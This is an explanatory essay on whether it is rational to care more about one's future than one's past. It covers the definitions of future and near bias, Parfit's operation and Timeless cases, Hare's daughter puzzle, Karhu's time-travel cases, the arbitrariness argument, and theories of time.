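# Is it rational to care more about one's own future than one's past?

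## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Time bias is a preference about when one's experiences happen, apart from how good or bad they are. Philosophers have discussed it since Plato, and economists have modelled one form of it since the 1930s. *Rationality and Time Bias* (Podgorski 2025) gives the example of a filmgoer who waits months for his favourite director's first film in ten years. The film is everything he hoped for, but he leaves a little sad because the evening is now in the past, and he envies friends who have yet to go.

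His friends will get no more from the film than he did. The only difference is that his evening is in the past and theirs is in the future. Most people also prefer their pain to be in the past, and would rather have forty good years ahead of them than forty behind them. The question is whether anything justifies these preferences, or whether people just happen to have them.

A person is *future-biased* if she prefers, other things equal, that good experiences lie in her future and bad ones in her past. If she knows only that the dentist either drilled her tooth yesterday or will drill it tomorrow, she hopes it was yesterday. A person is *near-biased* if she prefers, other things equal, that good experiences come sooner and bad ones later. If she can have the same dessert today or tomorrow, she chooses today. *Temporal neutrality* is the view that we have no reason to care more or less about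 an experience because of when it occurs relative to now. Someone who lived by it would be as pleased to learn that she enjoyed a concert last Friday as to learn that she will enjoy one just as much next Friday.

In this debate, "bias" is usually a purely descriptive term, not a criticism, as in *Exploring Arbitrariness Objections to Time Biases* by Latham, Miller and colleagues (2024). Callender's *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (2022) avoids the word and calls near bias "future discounting" and future bias "past discounting", which can confuse anyone who reads both literatures. Nearly all the arguments concern a person's own *hedonic* goods and evils, meaning pleasures and pains. Podgorski gives the main reason for this restriction, which is that theories of welfare agree that pleasure is good for people and pain is bad, but disagree about achievement and friendship.

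### Weights

Both biases come in degrees, and a little notation makes the degrees exact. Callender takes it from the economist Robert Strotz, who introduced it in the 1950s. Divide a life into days and let n be today. Let u(t) be how good or bad the experience on day t is for the person while she has it, positive for pleasure and negative for pain. Let w be a weight that depends on how far day t lies from today. The value of the life, as she sees it today, is then

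V(n) = Σ w(t − n) × u(t)

where the sum runs over every day of the life, past days included. The difference t − n is positive for days to come and negative for days gone. By convention w(0) = 1, since nobody discounts the present. (Strotz used an integral over continuous time, but the idea is the same.)

Suppose four people each make two comparisons. The first is between a pleasure of size 10 a year ago and one of size 6 a year from now. The second is between a pleasure of size 6 tomorrow and one of size 10 a year from now. The weights below are invented, and the weight for tomorrow is rounded to 1.

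| Person | Weight: a year ago | Weight: tomorrow | Weight: a year ahead | 10 a year ago or 6 a year ahead? | 6 tomorrow or 10 a year ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | the past 10 (10 against 6) | the later 10 (10 against 6) |
| Near-biased | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | the past 10 (5 against 3) | tomorrow's 6 (6 against 5) |
| Partly future-biased | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | the future 6 (6 against 5) | the later 10 (10 against 6) |
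| Absolutely future-biased | 0 | 1 | 1 | the future 6 (6 against 0) | the later 10 (10 against 6) |

The near-biased person gives less weight to events the further they are from today, whether past or future, so she is impatient without favouring the future as such. Someone can therefore have one bias without the other, although many people have both.

If a person gives past pain a weight of 0.5 relative to future pain, she now considers one hour of future pain as bad as two hours of the same pain in the past. At a weight of 0.1, one future hour is as bad as ten past hours. At zero, she prefers any amount of past pain to the slightest future pain. This is called *absolute future bias*, and Podgorski names Chris Heathwood as a philosopher who finds it reasonable.

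Someone might favour the future only to break ties, and otherwise prefer the larger pleasure or the smaller pain, whenever it occurs. No fixed weight below 1 on past experiences describes her preferences, since even 0.99 would lead her to give up a past pleasure for a slightly smaller future one. This case matters because, as the survey *Bias Towards the Future* points out, the arguments that future bias leads to bad choices all require a bias stronger than a tie-breaker.

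The weight depends on t − n and not on t alone, so the value a person puts on her life can change while the life stays the same. An absolutely future-biased filmgoer values the film at 10 on the morning of the screening and at 0 the next day, while a neutral one values it at 10 on both days. Podgorski's character Garfield would rather have pain on any other day than on a Monday, whether the Monday is past or future. His preference is odd, but it is tied to the calendar, so he ranks possible lives the same way every day. In Strotz's scheme, as Callender explains it, such a preference belongs in u, and w is reserved for preferences that shift as the present moves. Callender also notes that, because the scheme multiplies two separate factors, it cannot represent someone who cares little about her past at twenty and a good deal about it at sixty.

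### What only looks like time bias

These definitions depend on the phrase "other things equal". Latham, Miller and Norton (2023), in *Against a Normative Asymmetry between Near- and Future-bias*, explain it with a labradoodle named Annie, who would rather have her liver cake now than this evening. Perhaps she expects the cake to go stale, another dog to steal it, or her appetite to fade. If such worries fully explain her preference, she only appears to be near-biased. She is actually near-biased if she would still prefer to have the cake now without them. But some explanations describe the bias itself. Someone who takes an early reward because he cannot bear to wait is near-biased, so his impatience is not one of the things to be held equal.

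Uncertainty is the most familiar look-alike of time bias. A voucher for dinner in a year is worth less than dinner tonight, if only because the restaurant may close. Even firm neutralists accept this. Rawls, in a passage that *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes, allows a person to give a near advantage more weight because it is more certain. Uncertainty cannot be mistaken for future bias, though, because it supports the opposite preference. A past pleasure is certain and a future pain might never happen, so if certainty were all that mattered, one should want pleasures in the past and pains in the future.

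Anticipation is harder to rule out. A holiday next month brings four weeks of looking forward to it, whereas a holiday one took and has forgotten brings nothing more. Someone who prefers the first may just be counting more pleasure. Memory works the other way, since a holiday one remembers keeps giving pleasure after it ends. Ray, Vellodi and Wang (2024), in *Past and Future*, build an economic model in which the memory of past consumption adds to how well off a person feels now. A person in such a model has a stake in her past even if she gives past experiences themselves no weight. In the notation, looking forward and looking back are further experiences with their own u, and one has to count them before concluding anything about w. Philosophers often put amnesia into their examples for this reason.

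Many people also want their lives to get better over time. They would choose rags to riches over riches to rags, even with the same total happiness, and this can be mistaken for a preference for having good things ahead. Callender argues that it is compatible with neutrality. The two preferences differ in whether they change as the present moves. A woman who wants her best decade to come last wants this at twenty and is still glad at ninety that it did, whereas a future-biased woman of ninety would rather it were still to come. The wish for improvement concerns the order of events in a life, so it can't be captured by weighting each day separately and adding up the results. Podgorski compares it to wanting children after marriage rather than before, which we wouldn't call a bias about time.

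Philosophers dispute how cleanly one can make these separations in practice. Latham, Miller and Norton report Callender's doubts and have some sympathy with them, but they keep the distinction. It does seem indispensable, since nobody thinks it irrational to dislike stale cake.

### What "irrational" means

Podgorski uses "irrational" for someone who is making some kind of mistake. A defender of future bias could therefore make either of two claims. The modest claim is that future bias is rationally *permissible*, so neither the filmgoer nor a friend who is equally content with the film ahead or behind is making a mistake. The ambitious claim is that future bias is rationally *required*, so the friend is making a mistake. Ordinary reactions seem to favour the ambitious claim. In a variant of a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Podgorski imagines a patient who cannot remember whether her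 painful operation has happened yet. He thinks it would be bizarre if she merely shrugged on learning that it was still to come. An argument that future bias is only permissible would not show that anything is wrong with her reaction.

Philosophers also disagree about what irrationality is. On one conception, it is incoherence. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to bananas and bananas to apples is irrational because these preferences conflict. On the other conception, rationality also requires responding properly to reasons, so consistent preferences can still be irrational if nothing supports them. For example, the cartoon cat Garfield hates Mondays. His attitude is consistent, so only the second conception gives grounds to object to it.

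David Hume rejected the second conception in 1739. He held that reason can correct a poor choice of means or a desire that rests on a false belief, but cannot otherwise judge our desires. In a passage Podgorski quotes, he claims that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. If preferences need no reasons, then showing that future bias is arbitrary, that it draws a line where nothing important changes, would not show that it is irrational. Lowry and Peterson, whose view Podgorski also describes, reach a similar result without going as far as Hume. They accept that we have reasons for some desires, but hold that reason neither supports nor opposes others, which are therefore permissible by default.

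Some authors narrow the question to *prudential* rationality, roughly what a person should prefer given her own interests. If her interests are a matter of total pleasure, a future-biased person is imprudent almost by definition, since she will sometimes prefer a life with less of it. Podgorski objects that this settles little, because one could equally define a "competitive rationality" for people who want to win games, and nobody is at fault for not caring about games. Anyone who calls future bias imprudent still has to show that this kind of imprudence is a mistake all things considered.

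### The main positions

*Neutralists* hold that both biases are irrational. Rawls, following the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, wrote that "rationality implies an impartial concern for all parts of our life". The thesis *No tears for spilt milk* lists Brink, Dougherty, Greene and Sullivan as the recent defenders of this view. The *hybrid view* is that near bias is irrational but future bias is permissible or obligatory. Latham and colleagues list Heathwood and Hedden as holding that future bias is permissible, and Prior, Schlesinger, Craig and Pearson as holding that it is obligatory. *Permissivists* think neither bias is irrational. Hume's account of preference leads to this view, and Yu (2025), in *Time Biases and Rationality*, partly defends both biases.

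Some writers don't fit these positions. Żuradzki, in *Time-biases and Rationality*, reverses the hybrid view. He finds it very difficult to say what is wrong with near bias, but thinks future bias violates rationality in a basic sense. Economists mostly accept near bias provided the discount function, which gives the weight of a good according to its delay, has a particular shape. They leave the past out because nobody can now make decisions about it. Parfit is hard to place. *No tears for spilt milk* counts his remarks among the sources of neutralism, while Callender reports that most readers take him to think future bias rational. Accounts also differ on which view prevails. The thesis describes neutrality as widely accepted, whereas Greene, Holcombe and colleagues (2021), in *The Rationality of Near Bias toward both Future and Past Event*, call the hybrid view the traditional one.

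### What evidence could show

A preference can be universal and still be a mistake, so surveys of people's preferences cannot settle which preferences they ought to have. Evidence can still bear on the question indirectly.

A thought experiment can test whether future bias seems reasonable once anything that merely resembles it is removed. If nearly everyone still finds it reasonable, that is some evidence that it is, but the strength of the evidence depends on whether the judgment has a source that discredits it. Theories of time and of the self might identify a real difference between past and future experiences. Answering the charge that future bias is arbitrary would also require an argument that this difference is worth caring about.

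Arguments from choice start from a person's preferences and derive a series of decisions that leaves her worse off by her own standards. They can show that a bias harms her, but to conclude that it is irrational, one also needs the premise that a rational person's preferences would never expose her to that harm. Many Humeans prefer this kind of argument to the charge of arbitrariness because it appeals only to coherence. Similarly, one can prove mathematically which discount weights lead a person to reverse her own plans, but not whether such reversals are irrational.

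Experiments can test the factual premises of arguments about future bias. Some neutralists argue that people favour the future only for their own pains, not for other people's, and that such a selective preference cannot be a response to a reason. If people turn out to favour the future on behalf of others too, that argument fails. Podgorski adds that experiments could make the intuitions themselves more or less credible, though he notes that existing studies measure people's preferences and their causes, not whether people judge those preferences rational. If psychologists traced future bias to a general habit of ignoring whatever one cannot change, the intuition in its favour would be somewhat less credible, but an independent reason might still support the preference.

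## Thought experiments about past and future pain

People cannot choose to have had a pain yesterday, so their choices rarely show whether they would prefer a past pain to a future one. Philosophers instead imagine someone who does not know whether a pain is in her past or her future, and ask which she would hope for. Most of the debate starts from one such case, "My Past or Future Operations", in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

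### The operations

Parfit imagines himself in hospital for surgery that is completely safe and always works. He has to cooperate with the surgeon, so he cannot have an anaesthetic. He has had this surgery once before and remembers how painful it was. Because it hurts so much, the hospital now gives patients a drug afterwards that removes their memories of the last few hours.

Parfit imagines waking up, unable to remember going to sleep, and asking a nurse when his operation will be and how long it will take. She knows he is one of two patients but can't remember which. One had a ten-hour operation yesterday, the longest ever performed. The other will have a one-hour operation later today. While she checks, Parfit hopes that he has already suffered for ten hours. He thinks most of us would hope the same.

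The drug makes the comparison fair by removing differences in memory. Nobody remembers a future ordeal, and only some memories of past ordeals are themselves painful. After taking the drug, the patient is in much the same state of mind whichever operation he has. He believes that he suffered or will suffer, and he can imagine roughly how awful it is. The two beliefs differ only in tense and in the number of hours.

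Some writers hold that a person can ignore future pain if no memories will link it to the rest of her life. Parfit considers this claim controversial. It also does not apply here, because the patient will have all his memories during the operation and lose some only afterwards. Parfit compares him to someone who knows she is about to die and then learns that her death will be painful. She has reason to be concerned, although she will never remember the pain.

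For readers who still distrust the amnesia, Parfit adds a second version without it. In it, he remembers a long period of pain yesterday, but not how long it was. Either he suffered for five hours and the operation is over, or he suffered for two hours and will suffer for another hour later today. He again hopes that he suffered for five hours.

The patient's ignorance matters because it lets him have a preference about the past, which he can reveal without acting on it. Dougherty (2015) argues in *Future-Bias and Practical Reason* that the patient's relief on hearing that the pain is over would indicate such a preference. Parfit replies to the objection that we can't really want what nobody could bring about with the example of the Pythagoreans, who wanted the square root of two to be a rational number, which not even an omnipotent God could have arranged.

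The durations imply a minimum strength for the bias. If every hour hurts equally and past pain has w times the weight of future pain, the ten past hours count as 10w and the future hour as 1, so anyone who hopes for the ten past hours has a w below 0.1. In the second version she prefers five past hours (5w) to two past hours and one future hour (2w + 1), which only requires a w below one third. Both preferences go well beyond deciding between equally painful lives, since she is hoping for a life that contains more pain, but neither shows that w is zero.

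Parfit describes cases he calls "My Past Ordeals". In one, someone reminds him that he spent a month in agony ten years ago, which he had almost entirely forgotten. He expects he would be completely indifferent. Many people might be almost as unmoved by a month of agony ten years ahead, so he also imagines waking up thinking it is the 1st of May, then learning that it is the 1st of June and that he has just spent a month in agony. He might regret the lost time, or fear that the memories will return, but he doesn't think the agony itself would distress him. He adds a real example, three days of severe pain in 1979, which he can remember without any distress.

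Parfit believes most people are like him, though he knows a few who find the thought of their past pains mildly distressing. Dougherty thinks absolute future bias would be odd, because someone who had it would not care whether her childhood had been full of friendship and adventure or of bullying. Surveys cited in *What Justifies Our Bias Toward the Future?* (Karhu 2022) also suggest that most people give past pleasures some weight. Not being upset by a past pain is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because a person can feel nothing about a forgotten month of agony and still prefer that it had never happened.

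### Worry, dread and relief

People might prefer the past operation for reasons unrelated to its being past. Most obviously, a future operation could go wrong, whereas a patient who has had hers has survived it. Parfit therefore stipulates that the surgery is perfectly safe. Hare (2013), in *Time*, does the same in a more everyday case. A patient wakes with an aching jaw, and either had her wisdom teeth out on Wednesday under a weaker anaesthetic or will have them out on Thursday under a stronger one. Both operations are safe and have the same after-effects. These stipulations only work if readers accept them, and readers who know that real surgery carries risk may still imagine a little.

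Dread is harder to exclude. The patient whose operation is later today faces some unpleasant hours of waiting. Dougherty reports that the neutralist David Brink suggests we may have the intuition in favour of future bias simply because anticipating pain is painful. Brink says that his own intuition weakens when he sets this aside. To remove the dread, one could change the case so that the staff put the patient to sleep as soon as he has said what he hopes for, and wake him only for the surgery.

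But the difference in length between the operations limits how much dread can explain. A patient who cared equally about past and future pain would hope for the one-hour operation unless a few hours of dread were as bad as nine extra hours of surgery without anaesthetic. Dread may well strengthen the common answer, but it probably doesn't account for all of it.

Relief does not explain the preference for past pain over future pain either. It is pleasant to learn that an operation is over, but not pleasant enough to make up for nine more hours of agony. Relief also depends on the preference it would have to explain. Someone who did not mind whether her pain was past or future could be glad that the uncertainty had ended, but she would be equally glad whichever answer the nurse gave.

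### Timeless

Parfit also describes a man without future bias, whom he calls Timeless. Timeless is as distressed when he is reminded that he once had a month of agony as when he learns that he will have one, and past enjoyments please him as much as future ones.

In one thought experiment, a man called Timeless wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. The nurse tells him that his operation either lasted ten hours yesterday or will last ten hours later today, and he is gloomy because he had hoped for a shorter one. When she returns with the good news that it was yesterday, he is no less gloomy. He says the ordeal is just as long and painful, and just as much a part of his life. In a second version he has no amnesia, and visitors find him equally miserable the day before the operation and the day after.

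Parfit expects most of us to think that Timeless ought to be relieved that his pain is in the past, but he finds it hard to say why without begging the question. Saying that Timeless would "still" have to go through a future pain only repeats that the pain is in the future, which Timeless already knows. Parfit thinks his description of Timeless is coherent. If so, nobody can defend future bias by claiming that it is inconceivable to be without it.

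The example of Timeless may make neutrality look worse than it is. He is neutral because he minds past pain as much as most people mind future pain, but someone who was equally calm about both would be neutral too. Readers who find his misery excessive might be more comfortable with that calm, although Podgorski's patient, who shrugs on learning that her operation is still to come, also seems strange. Because the two ordeals are equally long, even a little dread would be enough to make the past one preferable. Anyone judging Timeless therefore has to set dread aside deliberately, whereas in the original case the past ordeal is nine hours longer, which mostly prevents dread from deciding the preference.

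### Other people's pain

Parfit then imagines that he is in exile and rarely hears from his widowed mother, who is fatally ill. He learns that she faces months of severe pain before she dies, and he is deeply distressed. A day later he learns that the timing was wrong, and that she has already suffered those months of pain and died. He does not think he would be greatly relieved, although he regards his own past suffering with indifference. He calls this "a surprising asymmetry" in our concern about our own pasts and other people's.

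The second message also tells Parfit that his mother has died, and this news could mask any relief even though he knew she would die soon. So he varies the story. If she were alive and free of pain, he would be less distressed about what she went through, which he thinks is because she would presumably be indifferent to it herself. If she had a month without pain before she died, he thinks that would matter little to him. If he had known about her suffering all along, it would still sadden him. The bias towards the future therefore seems to return, at least partly, in the one variant where she is still alive. Parfit's explanation is plausible, but his evidence for neutrality about when others suffer still comes mostly from cases where they are dead.

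Hare (2008), in *A puzzle about other-directed time-bias*, found that our attitudes to other people's pain depend on where they are. In one version of his argument, a father learns on Thursday morning that his daughter was due to have her wisdom teeth out, in either a more painful operation on Wednesday or a less painful one on Thursday. If he is standing by her bed while she sleeps, he hopes that she had the more painful operation yesterday. If she is at a remote monastery and he won't be in touch with her for two months, he hopes that she will have the less painful one today. Hare says that a large majority of the people he asked shared both preferences and felt that a parent who did not would be making "a kind of mistake" (quoted in Futility Closet's *The Nearby Daughter*, 2021).

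Hare then shows that the two preferences conflict. Suppose the daughter is at a monastery in either the far north or the far south of Japan. Her father flies north and her mother flies south. The father arrives early on Thursday and finds someone asleep, but it is too dark to tell whether it is his daughter. He is better than his wife at calming people before an operation, and she is better at comforting them afterwards. This leaves four possibilities.

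| | She is near, with her father | She is far, with her mother |
|---|---|---|
| She has had the more painful operation | A | B |
| She will have the less painful operation | C | D |

He prefers B to A because after an operation she is better off with her mother. He prefers A to C because when she is near, he wants her pain to be over. He prefers C to D because before an operation she is better off with him. He prefers D to B because when she is far away, he wants her to have less pain over her whole life. His preferences therefore form a circle.

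If rational people do not have circular preferences, the father has to change his. He could become neutral about his daughter's pain wherever she is, or future-biased about it wherever she is. Dougherty reports that Hare favours the second option. Neither option requires the father to change his attitude to his own pain, so the puzzle does not show that future bias about oneself is irrational.

Karhu offers a case that doesn't involve grief or a loved one. Two patients, Amy and Betty, each undergo two painful operations. Amy had her first yesterday, with five hours of pain, and Betty will have hers later today, with four. Tomorrow each will have a second operation, with five hours of pain. A doctor has one dose of a drug that would shorten either patient's second operation by an hour. Karhu suspects that almost everyone would give it to Amy, whose pain would otherwise total ten hours, compared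 with Betty's nine. But if only future pain mattered, Betty would have the stronger claim, because she has nine hours of pain ahead of her and Amy has five.

People may judge Amy's case as they do because they think about fairness over whole lives, rather than because they are neutral about each patient's pain. In several surveys that Karhu cites, most participants favoured the future on behalf of a third party as well. The asymmetry Parfit noticed is therefore less secure than his strong reaction suggests.

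### Disgrace, infidelity and football

Future bias seems to extend beyond physical pain. If Hare woke up unsure whether he had already had an awkward meeting with a colleague, he would want it to be over as much as he would want dental surgery to be over. But he finds no such preference when an event is bad for some reason other than the experience it involves.

In one of his examples, he imagines learning that his wife plans to be unfaithful to him this week, for the first time. He decides not to intervene and goes to Yorkshire to work on philosophy. After a while he no longer knows whether it has happened, and he guesses that he would not care whether it was in the immediate past or the immediate future. He would feel the same about a Super Bowl victory for the New York Jets, which he very much does not want, though it would not be bad for him in particular.

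Dougherty reports that Brink might even prefer a smaller disgrace in the future to a larger one in the past, which is the opposite of the usual preference about the operations. On this basis, Dougherty objects that it seems arbitrary to favour the future for some losses and not for others, which suggests that future bias does not come from a rational process.

A defender can answer that pain is bad because of what it is like while it lasts, whereas infidelity is bad because of what it means for a marriage, which does not end when the affair does. This difference also makes the cases hard to compare fairly. A disgrace last year may still be driving away someone's friends, whereas Parfit's operation has no lasting effects, not even a memory. Philosophers also mostly relied on their own reactions to support the claim that people are neutral between past and future events of this kind, until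 *Hedonic and Non-Hedonic Bias toward the Future* (2021) tested it experimentally.

### Time travel

In all these cases, a pain that is over for the patient is also in the past by the calendar. Karhu uses time travel to separate the two. He borrows the philosopher David Lewis's distinction between *external time*, the ordinary order of dates, and *personal time*, the order of events in a traveller's own life, roughly as her wristwatch would measure it.

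Suppose that tomorrow you will travel back to the year 1350 and undergo ten hours of excruciating pain on arrival. The pain is centuries in the past, but Karhu expects you to dread it as much as if it were going to happen in the present day. Now suppose instead that you had ten hours of such pain in your youth and have since moved to the fourteenth century. The pain is now centuries in the future, but Karhu expects you to feel much the same about it as if you had never travelled in time.

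| Case | By the calendar | In your own life | Expected reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain tomorrow, no time travel | future | ahead | strong concern |
| Pain in 1350, after you travel there tomorrow | past | ahead | strong concern |
| Pain in your youth, no time travel | past | behind | little concern |
| Pain in your youth, now that you live in the fourteenth century | future | behind | little concern |

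The expected reactions depend on whether the pain is ahead of you in your own life, not on its date. If people do react this way, future bias is a preference about personal time. Karhu admits that the last case might cause slight discomfort, because in a way the pain will come again, but he thinks this is minor.

Only imaginary cases can separate the two kinds of time in this way, so Karhu adds indirect support from near bias. In his example, doctors will freeze you, and you will wake to ten hours of agony. He predicts that almost nobody would care whether the freeze lasted a day or a hundred years, since either would seem to pass in an instant. Even people who would pay to postpone a pain by a century of ordinary life would gain nothing from postponing it by spending a century unconscious.

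The philosopher Kristie Miller independently reached a similar conclusion about external time, but Karhu reports that she doubts whether people are biased about personal time either. She imagines that you can have 1 unit of pain tomorrow and 5 yesterday, or none tomorrow and 7 yesterday, because someone can change the past to match your choice. She tentatively predicts that you would choose the first option, for a total of 6 units rather than 7. If so, people might care less about past pain only because they think no one can change it. Karhu has the opposite intuition. He would readily give himself seven hours of intense pain yesterday to avoid one hour of it in the future. He also cites an experiment in which people who believed they could affect their past pain were still future-biased, though less so.

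The time-travel cases do not show which feature of personal time matters. A traveller can anticipate the events ahead in her own life, she cannot yet remember them, and her present state will help to cause them. Any of these facts could explain her concern about them.

### How much an intuition can support

Parfit asks which of the operations we would hope for and whether that hope is irrational. He expects most of us to say it is not. Only the answer to the second question is a judgment about rationality, and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give it.

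Podgorski suggests that intuitions about cases may be the best evidence available, since he finds serious weaknesses in most of the other arguments on both sides. Dougherty, who thinks future bias is irrational, accepts that someone may reasonably be more confident that it is rational than that the premises of any argument against it are true. He does not expect a single argument to change that person's mind, but thinks that several together could reduce their confidence.

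On the opposing view, the intuition only reflects the bias, because nearly everyone who approves of future bias has it. Parfit considers how a neutralist could use evolution to support this. An evolutionary explanation does not by itself show that an attitude is unjustified. But if evolution would have given us future bias whether or not it was justified, its defenders cannot cite how widespread it is as evidence that it is justified. Even so, Parfit finds it hard to believe that we are irrational to be relieved when our suffering is over.

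Near bias offers a way to test whether people simply approve of the preferences they have. Most people have near bias, and evolution could explain it as easily as it could explain future bias. Yet Karhu notes that many people work hard to overcome near bias, while most find future bias sensible. So people do not automatically endorse their own biases. But the difference may have other explanations. Parfit points out that for more than two thousand years philosophers have taught people to care about their whole future, which may have shaped what we find intuitive. People also see the harm of near bias when a pain they postponed arrives and is worse, whereas hoping that an operation was yesterday does no obvious harm, so they have had much less occasion to question future bias.

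Phillips (2021), in *Why future-bias isn't rationally evaluable*, argues that nobody has future-biased preferences that we can assess as rational or irrational, at least on the current conception of future bias. If Phillips is right, both those who approve of the patient's hope and those who criticise it are mistaken.

If we can assess such preferences, the intuition better supports the claim that future bias is permissible than the claim that it is required. The stronger claim also implies that Timeless is making a mistake. Hare admits that no argument of his would convince an otherwise rational alien without future bias that she should have it. Parfit allows that the mistake may be so gross that no argument can correct it, but Timeless could say the same about our future bias.

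## Reasons offered for favouring the future over the past

Timeless would want a reason to be relieved that his pain is in the past, and Parfit found it hard to give one without begging the question. Defenders of future bias have appealed to the nature of time, our power over the future, and our emotions and relationships.

### The charge of arbitrariness

Neutralists think there is no reason to favour the future over the past. A pain hurts the same person just as much on Monday as on Wednesday, so they regard the difference between past and future pain as arbitrary.

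Philosophers first used this argument against near bias. Meghan Sullivan (2014), in *Featured Philosop-her*, traces it to Plato's *Protagoras*, which recommends an "art of measurement" to people who give too little weight to the distant future. Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* that the "mere difference of priority and posteriority in time" is no reasonable ground for caring more about one moment of consciousness than another. This covers the past too, although he explained it as a rule against preferring a smaller present good to a greater future one. Rawls likewise held that nobody has a reason to care more about her wellbeing at a particular time just because that time is near.

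Podgorski adapts the version against future bias from Sullivan's book *Time Biases* (2018):

1. A rational person's preferences do not depend on arbitrary differences.
2. It is an arbitrary difference whether an experience is past or future.
3. A future-biased person's preferences depend on whether an experience is past or future.
4. So future bias is irrational.

Nobody disputes that future-biased people care whether an experience is past or future, so a defender of future bias has to reject one of the other premises. Sullivan calls the first premise the Non-Arbitrariness Principle. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Time Biases* quotes her as applying it to people who are "prudentially rational".

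A difference is arbitrary in this sense if it gives no reason to prefer one thing to another. People who prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla therefore don't violate the principle, because their greater enjoyment of chocolate is a reason. Podgorski notes that someone who drinks poison in the reasonable belief that it is water is not irrational, so someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that it matters whether an event is past may not be irrational either. One way to avoid this problem is to ask only about people who know what reasons there are.

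Parfit's best-known example of an arbitrary preference is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. The man is otherwise normal and knows that Tuesdays are not special, but he does not care about pleasure or pain he will have on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit objects that the man draws an arbitrary line because his concern depends on a "purely positional" property. Neutralists make the same objection to drawing a line between past and future.

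Parfit also says that the pains on either side of such a line do not differ intrinsically, but that can't be what makes the preference irrational. As Podgorski points out, parents are not irrational to care more about their own child's pain than a stranger's, even though belonging to one's own child is not an intrinsic feature of a pain. So a defender of future bias needs to show that a pain's being past gives us a reason to mind it less, even if past and future pains are intrinsically alike.

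### Parity with near bias

Many philosophers accept this argument against near bias but not against future bias. In *Against Time Bias*, Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue that this hybrid view is untenable and that anyone who rejects near bias should be completely neutral. Phillips attributes similar reasoning to Parfit. The argument that near bias is irrational relies on the claim that when something happens does not by itself affect its value, but whether something is past or future is also just a matter of when it happens.

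The parity argument's conclusion is conditional, and permissivists escape it by accepting both biases. A hybrid theorist can also object to near bias on grounds other than arbitrariness. Many economists, for example, criticise certain forms of discounting because they make people exploitable. Someone who relies only on this objection can consistently accept future bias, unless future bias also makes people exploitable. The argument is strongest against those who follow Sidgwick and Rawls in thinking that timing itself is never a reason.

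Neutralists usually do more than call near bias arbitrary. As Greene describes their position in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, impatience also gives people less pleasure overall by their own estimate, and evolution can explain why they are impatient anyway. Evolution could explain future bias too, but it is less obvious that future bias reduces anyone's pleasure, since people cannot normally trade past pleasures for future ones.

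Latham and colleagues distinguish the general argument from arguments that appeal to patterns of preference, such as people's supposed neutrality about when others suffer. A neutralist who uses one of these need not assume that timing is always irrelevant, but she must say which of the conflicting preferences is at fault. According to the survey *Bias Towards the Future*, neutralists blame people's preferences about their own pain, because people are more dispassionate about the pain of others. A defender of future bias could instead resolve the conflict by favouring the future in other people's lives too, as Hare recommends to the father whose daughter needs surgery.

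### The Humean reply

Humeans reject the opening premise, since they deny that rational preferences need reasons. Sullivan thinks the ban on arbitrary preferences is an elementary requirement of consistency. Podgorski disagrees, because someone who prefers apples to oranges for no reason has not contradicted herself.

He also describes a reply for people who accept that preferences need reasons. Suppose that getting what she wants is good for a person, as desire-satisfaction theories of wellbeing imply, and that she has reason to care about her own wellbeing. If she wants her pain to be in the past, then having it there is in one way better for her, which gives her a reason for her preference. This reason can't have produced the preference, because it exists only because she has the preference. But she could start with an arbitrary preference and keep it because satisfying it is good for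 her. Podgorski develops the idea for Garfield's dislike of Mondays, and it works equally well for future bias.

These replies also excuse near bias and Future Tuesday Indifference, which makes them unattractive to hybrid theorists. Parfit found Future Tuesday Indifference so clearly irrational that he rejected theories that permit it, while the philosopher Sharon Street has defended it. A Humean also cannot say that Timeless is making a mistake, because criticising him requires a reason that applies to him whatever he wants.

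### The passage of time

Perhaps the reason is that past pain is over. In *Thank Goodness that's Over* (1959), the philosopher Arthur Prior responds to N. L. Wilson, who seemed to think that one could replace any tensed statement with a tenseless one and a date. Prior's counterexample is "Thank goodness that's over", said when an ordeal ends. It does not mean "Thank goodness that ends on Friday 15 June 1954", even if someone says it on that day. A student could have known for months that her exams would end on 15 June without feeling any relief. Nor is she thanking goodness that her exams ended at the same time as her remark, and Prior asks why anyone should.

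This argument is about meaning, but it suggests another about reality. If the student's relief is about a fact, and no fact about dates seems to be the right one, perhaps there is a further fact that the exams are over. On the *dynamic view* of time, there are such facts, because time really passes and events are future, then present, then past. On the *static view*, events are only earlier or later than one another, and an event is past only relative to some other time. Podgorski compares this to the way an object can be on someone's left. If the static view is true, caring more about the future looks like caring more about what happens on one's left than on one's right.

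A static theorist then has to explain why people feel relief. Maclaurin and Dyke (2002), in *‘Thank goodness that’s over’*, argue that this challenge involves several questions, although the debate had focused on what relief is about, and they give an evolutionary account of relief. Hoerl, in *Tense and the Psychology of Relief*, thinks that existing discussions, including Prior's, do not explain relief satisfactorily. He distinguishes relief that something is over from relief that things did not turn out worse, and links the first kind to people's ability to make fairly sophisticated plans. If evolution or planning explains relief, then relief is only weak evidence that time passes.

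Even if the student's exams are really over, we still need to explain why that should please her. Some versions of the dynamic view seem to do so, because they imply that past and future events are not equally real. The table shows what each theory would support if experiences mattered more when they were real, or when they had the special status of the present.

| Theory | What exists | What it would support |
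|---|---|---|
| Static view | all times equally | no preference about timing |
| Presentism | only the present | pain in the past or future rather than now |
| Moving spotlight | all times, but the present has a special status | pain in the past or future rather than now |
| Growing block | the past and present | pleasure in the past, pain in the future |
| Shrinking block | the present and future | pleasure in the future, pain in the past |

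If a patient either had an operation with ten hours of pain yesterday or will have one with an hour of pain later today, presentism implies that both operations are equally unreal, so their reality gives the patient no reason to prefer either. On the growing block theory, yesterday's pain would be real and today's would not exist yet, so the patient should hope for the operation later today, which is the opposite of what future bias favours.

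Only the shrinking block supports the usual preference, and almost nobody believes it. Podgorski names two rare exceptions, Casati and Torrengo, who argue that it is at least no worse than the growing block. He doubts that it would justify the preference even if it were true. Some growing-block theorists say the present is special because the past exists but is "dead", meaning that nobody in it is conscious any more. A shrinking-block theorist could say the same about the future. But if future pains exist without anyone feeling them, their existence now is no reason to dread them.

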